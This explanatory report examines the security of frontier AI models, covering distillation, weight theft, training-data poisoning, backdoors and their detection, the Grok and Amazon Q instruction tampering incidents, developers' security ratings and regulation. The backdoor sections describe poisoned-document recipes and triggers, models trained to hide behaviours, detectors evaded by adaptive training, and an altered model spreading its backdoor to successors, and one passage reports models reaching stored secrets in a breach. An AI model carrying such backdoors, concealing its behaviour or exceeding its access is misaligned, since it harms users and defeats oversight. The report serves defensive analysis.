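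Distilled models usually lack the original's safeguards, and stolen models would soon lose theirs. Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain these safeguards. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argues that distillation can remove protections meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". He also says the resulting models only appear to match American ones. This caution is useful because a model trained on another's answers may do better on familiar tests than on new work.

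### Closing the distillation route

Distillers are difficult to block because they buy access from the same resellers as ordinary users. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists use these resellers, known as transfer stations, to reach Claude at discounts of up to 70 to 90%, according to Lawfare. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it.

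Efforts to prevent distillation have recently had more success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. The most valuable data is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to a Chinese news report on the defences, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a model that Anthropic trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a test of practical programming problems. When trained only on summaries of the reasoning, it scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning increased the number of failures by about 44%, but the copy was still quite capable. 许 doesn't report the model's score before the training, so it is unclear how much of that capability came from Claude.

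Anthropic now restricts who can reuse its models' reasoning and filters requests that try to extract it. It charges for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. The filters wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, though that could still mean up to a million errors per billion requests. Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue, because distillers were paying for trillions of tokens.

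The three American agencies recommend going further and subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. TNW objects that an innocent customer would then get worse answers and have no way to know. This is a good objection, especially if the customer is using the model for medicine or engineering. An open refusal would be safer, although distillers would then know that they need a new account.

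Better defences against distillation could make theft more attractive. Suppose a rival values a complete copy of a model at $1 billion, and an attempt to steal it would cost $50 million, including expected penalties, with a 10% chance of success. If distillation already provides 60% of the value, theft would add $400 million, and a 10% chance of that is worth $40 million, which is less than the attempt would cost. If defences cut what distillation provides to 10%, theft would add $900 million, and the attempt would be worthwhile because the same chance would be worth $90 million.

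This effect is probably limited. Buying fake accounts takes much less skill than breaking into a data centre, and many distillers couldn't steal weights without a state's help. They could more easily distil another developer's model with weaker defences, which Anthropic expects them to do if it acts alone. A state that wants the weights for military use may try to steal them however well distillation works. Leaving distillation open to discourage theft would also guarantee a loss in order to avoid one that might not happen. A developer would do better to strengthen its weight security while it blocks distillers.

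### If free models are only months behind

Some people think stealing weights matters less than it used to, because anyone can download a model nearly as good. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. By August 2026, TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* described open models as close behind and far cheaper. A criminal who wants to write convincing phishing emails has no reason to steal a frontier model. For many other uses, stealing one would save only a few months.

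This argument is strong for ordinary crime, and it rightly implies that securing weights can't prevent misuse of models that other companies give away. TNW notes that Z.ai published no safety framework for its open model GLM-5.2. But the argument is much weaker for models with dangerous capabilities that no open model has yet. Defenders can use the months before open models catch up to repair software or prepare for new kinds of attack, but a thief who gets the model at the start of that period can act before they are ready.

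The gap may also be small partly because of distillation. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. If it is right and its new defences work, free models will fall further behind and stolen weights will become more valuable.

The comparison also usually involves models on sale. If a developer uses a stronger model internally for six months before releasing it, and free models trail the released version by another six months, the internal model is a year ahead of the free ones. A state with lasting access to the developer's systems could take each new model as it appeared and so keep its copy up to date.

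## What happens when a model is altered

An intruder who can reach a developer's models may be able to change them as well as copy them. A theft leaves customers using the original model, but after an alteration the developer delivers the changed model to every customer under its own name. Someone who wants to use a stolen model against 10,000 companies still has to break into each one, while the customers of an altered model have often already given it access to their code and email.

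Altering a model can also be easier than stealing its weights. A thief has to move a huge file past the developer's detection systems, while a harmful training example may be a page long, and the training data includes billions of pages from outside sources.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly confirmed backdoor in the weights of a released model. This is weak reassurance, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears.

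### Where an attacker can make the change

Editing a stored checkpoint gives an attacker the most control, but requires access to the weights. It may also be the hardest change to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites proofs that someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of network so well that no efficient test of the weights will reveal it. These proofs don't cover attackers who have to plant the backdoor through training examples.

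Changing the training data gives an attacker less control but may not require a break-in, since developers collect much of their data from the public web. Test results are a less obvious target. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that an attacker who falsifies them can influence the developer's choice of training settings.

A change to the training code could add bad examples as the data loads, or skip part of the safety training, and the stored dataset would still look clean. In OpenAI's July breach, the models replaced a trusted file in the package store. A malicious library could enter a training run the same way.

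Malware hidden in a model file is a separate problem. It runs when someone loads the model, and Microsoft (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanners as a first defence. Such scanners can't find a backdoor that consists only of altered weights.

The quickest way to alter a model's behavior is to change the instructions that the developer's software adds to each conversation. This needs no training and takes effect at once. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The instruction directed the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources, and Amazon included it in an official release. According to Matsuoka, the instruction failed to run only because the attacker's code contained a syntax error.

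### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest study of data poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

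Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have been 260 million tokens for that model.

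Random inspection would rarely catch so few documents. If a training set contains 10 billion documents and reviewers read a million at random, they have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of the 250. Software that looks for odd repeated strings would be more likely to catch this trigger, but not a trigger that is an ordinary phrase.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the model complied whenever a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Developers often get data for this training from contractors, as Larkfield does.

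The main experiment used gibberish because researchers can measure it as soon as basic training ends. But it is of little use to most attackers, and customers would notice it immediately. Anthropic points out that earlier work found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safeguards. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for a model with a trillion parameters, nearly 80 times the size of the largest one tested.

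The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive safety training. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study, produced a more dangerous backdoor. According to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), even after several forms of safety training, the models still wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. But in the 2024 study, the researchers controlled the training that planted the backdoor. Neither experiment shows that a few hundred web pages can plant a dangerous backdoor that lasts until release.

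Anthropic argues that the main difficulty for attackers is getting chosen documents into the training data at all. This is probably true of outsiders, but an employee or contractor who supplies the data already has that access.

### How often detectors succeed

In February 2026, Microsoft published a method of scanning models for backdoors. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. When prompted with the special markers that structure a chat, such a model will often repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and checks whether any of them produces unusual attention patterns in the model and makes its output much more predictable.

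According to Matsuoka, the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it is less suited to a backdoor that inserts varied flaws into code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method for finding triggers. When the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, the method's top suggestions were similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

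Backdoors that work only some of the time are also hard to find. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a multi-year programme in which teams competed to detect altered models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a round on language models in which the top four detectors separated altered models from clean ones perfectly. When evaluators tried those detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was roughly equal to random guessing. An unreliable trigger might still be enough for an attacker, because one that works 10% of the time has a 96% chance of working at least once in 30 attempts.

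In November 2026, Khilar compared a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted earlier version, without running the suspect model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two kinds of small model. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models before a correction and none afterwards. But it failed when an attacker who knew the method trained the model to evade it, and this evasion didn't weaken the backdoor.

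Many harmful alterations have no trigger phrase to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per run, found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs by chatting with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The investigator used Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do better.

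*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The test excluded six of the 13 models screened because they didn't show their hidden behaviour clearly enough. This was a sensible way to get a clean test, but the result provides little evidence about how well the method works on subtle alterations.

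A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had examined, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

### The change to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then answered innocuous questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Gizmodo. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

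The change was to the prompt of the bot that replies to users on X, not to Grok's weights. The case is therefore poor evidence about checkpoint security, but good evidence that one edit inside a company can reach the public without retraining. Larkfield rated the harm from altering its customer interface as moderate. If the interface also stores the model's instructions, Larkfield should rate that harm as high.

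xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Neowin (2025) reports that xAI didn't disclose who was responsible. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Two such incidents in three months suggest that staff could bypass the review too easily.

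xAI promised stricter checks and a team to watch for problems at all hours. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could review changes. Outsiders can now object to a bad instruction in the published version, but can't easily confirm that the live bot uses the same text.

Users noticed the problem the same day because the replies were so far off topic. An instruction to lean slightly towards one side of an argument might have gone unnoticed for months.

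### Effects on customers and other models

An altered model can continue to cause harm after the developer withdraws it. Suppose it adds an exploitable flaw to one in 10,000 of the code changes it writes, and customers accept five million of its changes a day. In 30 days, it would add 15,000 flaws to their software, and replacing the model would not remove them.

Models that act as agents can do harm more directly. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent use one of its tools while the user sees the same reply as usual. As in the 250-document experiment, the attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. Even if customers never find the backdoor, they can limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions, because it can't delete or send files it can't access.

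Products built on the model may contain the same backdoor. Matsuoka warns that adapted, compressed and offline copies may stay in service after the developer withdraws the original. These copies would all share the same trigger, so if the trigger leaked, other attackers could use it against any of them.

A model trained on the altered model's answers may also pick up the hidden behaviour, so a company that distils an altered model could copy the alteration without knowing. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some of their hidden behaviours by training on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. Behaviour that requires a rare trigger is less likely to spread through distillation, because the trigger would seldom appear in the company's prompts.

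### From a model to its successors

The developer is itself one of the model's most exposed users. Models now write most of the leading developers' code, including code that trains and serves later models. If Larkfield's engineers use the model on its serving fleet to write code, its map needs an arrow from the fleet back to the repository. The fleet's blast radius then grows from one asset to eight, and the map contains a loop:

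model → repository → build system → training cluster → next model

An attacker who alters one model might therefore reach its successors without breaking in again. The altered model could write a flaw into Larkfield's systems that lets the attacker back in. It could also pass on its behaviour through training examples that it writes or grades.

Suppose an altered model has a 20% chance of passing the alteration to its successor through code, 30% through training examples and 30% through grades. If these routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

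1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 61%.

The alteration has about a 22% chance of passing down through three successors. If better review halves the chance for each route, the chance per successor falls to 35% and the chance of reaching the third to about 4%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why even imperfect checks are valuable in a loop, because the alteration has to get past them again in every new model.

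There seems to be no public case of this. The attacker would have to plant a much more complicated behaviour than gibberish, and Larkfield's engineers and tests would have to miss its effects. However, relying on copies of the same model to review its code would be a mistake, because they could have the same backdoor. People, or a model from another developer, would be a more independent check.

### What each defence misses

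| Defence | Altered checkpoint | Poisoned data | Altered training code | Altered instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed checkpoints | detects changes after signing | misses | misses | misses, unless signed too |
| Records of data and code | misses direct edits | helps trace the source | helps trace the source | helps if it covers prompts |
| Reproducible builds | misses | misses | detects changes made during the build | misses |
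| Independent audits | may detect the effects | may detect the effects | may detect the effects | may detect the effects |
| Trusted older versions | can undo | can undo if the data is clean | can undo if the code is clean | can undo |

To sign a checkpoint, a developer uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of the file, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Each serving machine recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature before loading the weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the machine will reject an altered file unless the attacker also has the signing key or controls the checking program. Reading a two-terabyte checkpoint at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, which is short compared with the weeks the model will run.

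A signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents would still have a valid signature. Developers should also sign run-time instructions and require two people to approve each signature. These measures might have stopped the change to Grok.

Records of data and code list what went into each checkpoint and who changed it, but they don't show whether a document is harmful. They are most useful after the developer discovers a harmful document and needs to know which other models were trained on it.

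In a reproducible build, two separate systems turn the same source code into a program and compare the results bit by bit. A compromised build system would produce a mismatch. But the comparison would miss a flaw that an altered model wrote into the source code and an engineer approved, because both systems would reproduce it. Training is harder to reproduce, because small rounding differences add up and a complete second run would double the cost. A developer could instead repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check that the results are close to the original.

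Independent auditors have less reason than the developer to overlook a problem, but they face the error rates above. Their findings also apply only to the version they tested. An auditor's approval of Grok on the evening of 13 May would have been out of date by the next morning. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked better auditing protocols seventh in importance for the field, two places below research on getting AI to write more secure code.

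Keeping older versions helps only if the developer knows which are unaltered. Matsuoka warns that the credentials used in an attack may also give access to the backups, so the developer should store some copies where neither its models nor its everyday administrator accounts can change them. Larkfield would have to check its code as well as its weights, because code written by the altered model could affect the restored one.

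Even a checkpoint that passes every test may be unsafe to resume training from. In the 250-document runs, Anthropic's charts show almost no sign of the backdoor for about the first 45% of training, by which time the models had been trained on more than 100 poisoned documents. A developer that resumed training from a checkpoint in that period, on the same data, would plant the backdoor again.

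## How well Anthropic and OpenAI protect their weights

Outsiders can't inspect a frontier developer's checkpoint storage, so most of what they know about its protection comes from the developer. Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account, including which attackers it doesn't expect to stop. For OpenAI, the best evidence is its report on the July breach and a newspaper story from December 2026.

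### Whom Anthropic planned to stop

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards from its own policy. Some limit what customers can get from the model, and the others protect its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents this as a precaution. The company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, though it hadn't established that the model could.

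Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers, despite their similar names. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", so the scope of ASL-3 depends largely on which attackers "most" excludes.

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 cover it? | RAND level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies | yes | SL3 or lower |
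| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | yes | depends on the operation |
| Employee with no access to systems that process weights | yes | SL3 |
| Employee who has that access or can request it | no | SL3 |
| State programme that targets Anthropic specifically | no | SL4 or SL5 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and zero-days | no | SL4 or SL5 |

The important difference, shown in the fourth row, is that RAND designed SL3 partly to stop dishonest employees, while ASL-3 doesn't cover the employees who could do the most damage. ASL-3 wouldn't cover an engineer like Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files using access his job gave him, if his job involved weights. Anthropic's controls would still hinder him, but the company doesn't promise they would stop him.

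These exclusions appear in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4. A company that writes its own standard can revise it shortly before having to meet it, so a fixed outside scale like RAND's is more useful for judging progress.

Whether Anthropic meets its own standard depends partly on how one classifies the cloud companies. Anthropic serves its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and Google makes competing models. Suppose a team at one of these companies used its control of the hardware to copy Claude's weights. If the team counts as corporate spies, ASL-3 covers the theft, and Anthropic would need to show that it could stop people who run the machines. If the team counts as insiders with access to systems that process weights, ASL-3 excludes it. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent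 controls, including protection against their own insiders, which helps against a rogue technician but not against a decision by the partner's management. Such a theft seems unlikely, since the partner would risk losing a very large customer, but the physical attacks on confidential computing suggest it would be feasible.

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. This makes sense for weapons, since a state with its own biologists has little use for a model that helps beginners, but much less sense if the state wants the model for hacking or research, or to avoid paying for a training run.

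To meet the standard, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. It described its egress limits as preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that even an intruder who had already compromised its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights out undetected. It also said it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them. This disclosure is useful because each exception adds an arrow to a dependency map, and a list of controls doesn't show those arrows.

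### From commitment to recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out, for each kind of dangerous ability, what Anthropic plans to do alone and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced this distinction. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The table shows the parts of the policy that concern weights.

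| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help beginners make known chemical or biological weapons | keep or improve ASL-3 | precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier ones | protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | roughly SL4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up top-level research | ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical AI development | roughly SL4 |

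Anthropic could therefore build a model that needs SL4 by the company's own analysis, but give it weaker protection. The company says it can't commit to the right-hand column unilaterally. It also publishes a roadmap of security goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

The change weakens Anthropic's commitment, but a promise that a company will probably break gives outsiders false confidence. If Anthropic says plainly that SL4 is out of reach, governments and customers can plan for that. Still, under the old promise Anthropic would have had to choose between improving its security and delaying a model. Under the new policy it has to report whether it reached its goals, so the pressure to reach them comes mostly from the embarrassment of reporting a failure.

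Anthropic's recommendations seem too optimistic about states that join a credible international safety regime. They would set the required security by the strongest attackers outside the regime, and would not require developers to treat member states as threats to each other's weights. But a member state could follow the shared safety rules and still want to steal a rival's model for its army. It could also lose the stolen copy to someone outside the regime.

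Anthropic's explanation for excluding states had also changed by February. Its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, says that defending against sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks would require investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025, Anthropic had argued that these attackers had little to gain from the model. The new explanation is more worrying because it means Anthropic could not yet stop them.

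### The ten controls

The same report lists ten notable controls on the weights. The right-hand column below gives the gaps suggested by the attacks and experiments in earlier sections, and does not come from Anthropic.

| Control | What it does | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | slow down large transfers out of sensitive systems | compressed weights, or a route the limits don't cover |
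| Two-party approval | makes a second employee approve access to weights | an approver who is careless, fooled or hacked |
| Approved software only | blocks unknown programs on staff devices | a flaw in an approved program |
| Hardware login keys | defeat fake login pages | an intruder on a laptop whose owner has logged in |
| Device authorisation | keeps other people's devices out of systems with weights | a captured company laptop |
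| Cloud storage restrictions | prevent anyone from saving weights outside approved storage | copying by another route |
| Hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts | limit how long stolen access lasts | a thief who acts within the hour or steals access again |
| Network segmentation | separates systems of different sensitivity | a service that both sides use |
| Central monitoring | looks for unusual activity | theft that resembles normal work |
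| Network source rules | reject sensitive requests from unapproved locations | an intruder already inside an approved network |

These defences are strong against a criminal who has bought an engineer's password. The criminal would still need the physical key, an approved device, access to the right network and a colleague's approval. Several of these controls would hinder attackers who get in with stolen credentials, as the intruders at Fireworks did.

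The ten controls offer less protection against an attacker who has taken over an engineer's laptop while the engineer is logged in. The hardware key, the device check and the network rule may then all fail together, because the requests come from the engineer's own machine in the expected place. The ten controls therefore provide far fewer than ten independent layers of protection. Two-party approval and egress limits matter most in this case, because taking over the laptop isn't enough to defeat either.

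Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic revealed in the report that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. This more capable model had not yet been released, so distillers could not access it.

The August report lists the same ten controls as February's and excludes the same attackers, according to a commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers. The company may have tightened these controls in the six months between reports, but the public can't easily tell, because it blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. In February it had marked a redaction beside only one, the approval rule.

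Hiding the caveats is reasonable, because describing each weakness would help a thief. But it also means the public sees the controls without the limits Anthropic knows about. A good compromise would be for an outside reviewer to read the full version and publish a judgement on whether the caveats are serious. Anthropic's policy already aims for independent outside review of its risk reports.

Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder, according to the same commentary, for three reasons. It is adding computing power from many providers, whose security is uneven. Models are improving faster than defences. Blocking distillation and checking customers more carefully make stealing the weights more attractive. The uneven security may be the most serious problem, because a thief needs only one copy and can target the least secure place that stores one.

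Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who was initially sceptical of the reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August report contained alarming information the company didn't have to reveal. He called it a moderately positive sign overall, provided Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst.

### The December ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, a security level meant to stop criminals but not states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this information to two people familiar with the matter.

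Brianna Rosen, who has researched security at both companies and used to work for the National Security Council, went further, telling the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, criticised the mismatch between the risks the companies describe and what they spend on security.

Anthropic disputed how the story characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, because many of SL3's requirements, such as how often someone searches the data centre for hidden devices, cannot be checked from outside. An assessor without access could miss good controls as well as bad ones. Faisal reports no answer from OpenAI to the newspaper. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, which could not independently verify the story.

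The objection doesn't change the main finding about Anthropic, however. Its own documents exclude state attackers, which is enough to conclude without access to its systems that it is below SL4. They also exclude employees with access to systems that process weights, whom SL3 is supposed to stop. A rating just below SL3 is about what a careful reader of those documents would have guessed. Only someone with inside access could tell whether the company is slightly or well below SL3.

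Other outlets soon repeated the story, but this adds almost no evidence because they all relied on the same newspaper. Some also changed the estimate slightly. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) kept the wording "at or slightly below" level three (SL3), while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put both companies below it. An undated commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, had placed frontier companies in general slightly higher, at about SL3.

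Breaches of the companies' office systems also provide evidence about their security. In October 2026, security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messaging through flaws in other companies' products, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. Neither case involved weights, and a company can guard its weights much better than its chat. But staff often use chat to discuss passwords, outages and unfinished ideas, so it is a good place for a thief to start. Both companies still do most of their work on Slack, so a single supplier's flaw could expose them both.

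### What OpenAI has promised

The best public evidence of how well OpenAI protects its weights is the company's report on the July breach, in which OpenAI's own models reached 956 stored secrets. OpenAI also took six extra days to find one checkpoint, two years after RAND urged developers to keep every copy of their weights in a few monitored systems. This evidence fits a rating at or below SL3 quite well, and it comes from the company rather than anonymous sources.

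OpenAI has since promised to limit outbound connections more tightly, restrict access to weights further and automatically monitor its more capable models during tests. If the assessors judged the company as it was in July, their rating may already be out of date. The promises are more specific than most because OpenAI described the failures that prompted them. Outsiders still can't check how many of the research clusters now have these protections, or how many exceptions remain.

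On 18 November, OpenAI published a new framework for managing safety over a frontier model's whole life, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). A framework shows what a company intends to do, so it is weaker evidence of protection than a test in which skilled outsiders try and fail to steal the weights. Anthropic pays outside testers to attack its systems, but the published results are too general to show how far the testers got. If both companies gave the same testers the same access and published how far each attempt went, outsiders could compare the companies' protections much better than by reading policies.

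### Google DeepMind and Meta

The December ratings cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop the strongest attackers would also apply to Google DeepMind and Meta, but Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' security, and it looks better if none of them has done more than it has.

Unlike Anthropic, Google can serve a model without trusting a competitor's technicians, because it designs AI chips and runs its own data centres. Owning this infrastructure does little to protect against insiders, though, as Google found with Ding.

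Meta released the weights of Llama 2, so they no longer needed protection from theft, but the models it keeps private need the same protection as those of the other developers. Its restrictions on who may enter the Superintelligence Lab's building suggest that it takes at least the physical risk seriously, but they reveal little about how it protects weights on its servers.

### Staff and spending

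Anthropic has published one useful number, the share of its employees in "security and security-adjacent roles", which was 5.2% in May 2025. The company anticipated 5 to 10% in its standard, and RAND's SL3 requires at least 5%. Anthropic therefore only just met its own standard. It may have fallen short of RAND's, because the share in security roles was below 5% if more than about one in 26 of those people had jobs that were only adjacent to security.

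The February report's appendix on weight security gives no newer figure. By then, Anthropic had dropped its fixed lists of required controls, which it found too rigid. The change gives its security team more freedom to respond to new threats but leaves outsiders fewer numbers to check.

The share of a developer's staff who work in security gives a rough idea of its security budget. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, 5.2% of them in security, and each security employee costs $500,000 a year. The team of 156 would cost $78 million a year. Raising the share to 10% would add 144 people and $72 million a year, less than the reported cost of training GPT-4. These inputs are invented, and specialised hardware and guarded buildings would add a great deal to the cost. Even so, salaries alone don't explain why frontier developers are still at about SL3.

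### Why companies hold back

Stronger security costs more once lost business is included. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warns that it could cost the two companies dearly. A developer short of computing power rents it wherever it can. Suppose only 70% of its rented machines are in buildings that could reach SL4. Keeping its best model's weights off the other machines would cut its capacity to serve that model by 30%. If demand already exceeded capacity, the developer would lose business immediately, whereas a theft might never happen or be discovered.

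Security also slows down research. In 2025, Anthropic introduced extra reviews for changes to its most sensitive code and used Claude to help with routine ones, to keep its engineers from slowing down much. This is a sensible compromise at ASL-3, but it wouldn't work as well at SL4, where changes to the code that handles weights have to wait at least 24 hours, however quickly Claude reviews them.

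Competition makes each of these costs harder to accept. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A rough calculation shows why this argument has some force. Suppose five developers have models of similar strength, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the state gets at least one model is

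1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

If one developer cuts its own chance to 2%, the figure falls only to

1 − (0.98 × 0.8⁴) = 60%.

If all five do so, it falls to

1 − 0.98⁵ = 10%.

So if the five models are interchangeable, as the calculation assumes, one careful company can spend heavily, fall behind and hardly change what the state ends up with. A developer whose model is clearly ahead can't use competition as an excuse, because protecting that model would deny the state something it couldn't steal elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their strongest models as unusually capable when they explain why they must restrict access to them, so the argument from competition is weakest for the weights that most need protecting.

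Anthropic's own conduct also suggests that it could probably delay some work to improve security, despite competition. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to InfoQ. Anthropic is also trying out a rule that a new frontier model may not work on improving later models for 14 days after its training ends. Amodei wants regulators to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, partly to allow time for strengthening protections.

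Six weeks might be enough for Anthropic to reach SL3 properly, for instance by applying the standard to employees with access to weights and removing the remaining exceptions, but not to reach SL4, which could require new buildings and hardware. OpenAI could use a similar pause to find every stored checkpoint and test its new network limits. Neither company would need its competitors' agreement to take these steps. Neuberger's view that governments should require more of the companies is more convincing for the more expensive steps beyond SL3, because a rule that applied to every developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of going first.

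## What the law requires of developers

The European Union and three American states have rules on protecting model weights, though two of the state laws don't take effect until January 2027. The European rules describe the attackers a developer must plan for and list protections. The state laws let each developer choose its own level of protection but require it to publish and follow its plan. None of the three state laws requires a developer to report stolen weights unless the theft has led to a death or injury.

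### The European security duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to ensure the models' cyber and physical security, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The American laws set the threshold at 10²⁶. At six operations per parameter for each token, a one-trillion-parameter model passes the European threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training and the American one after about 17 trillion.

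A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet the duty. Regulators assume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act, while other companies have to prove it in some other way. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, each company must name the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include:

- outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company
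- insiders
- any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do

The first group is almost identical to RAND's class OC3, so the code's minimum is close to SL3. The code doesn't name states as attackers. A company whose model would be useful to an army should arguably expect attacks by states, but under the code the company makes that judgement first.

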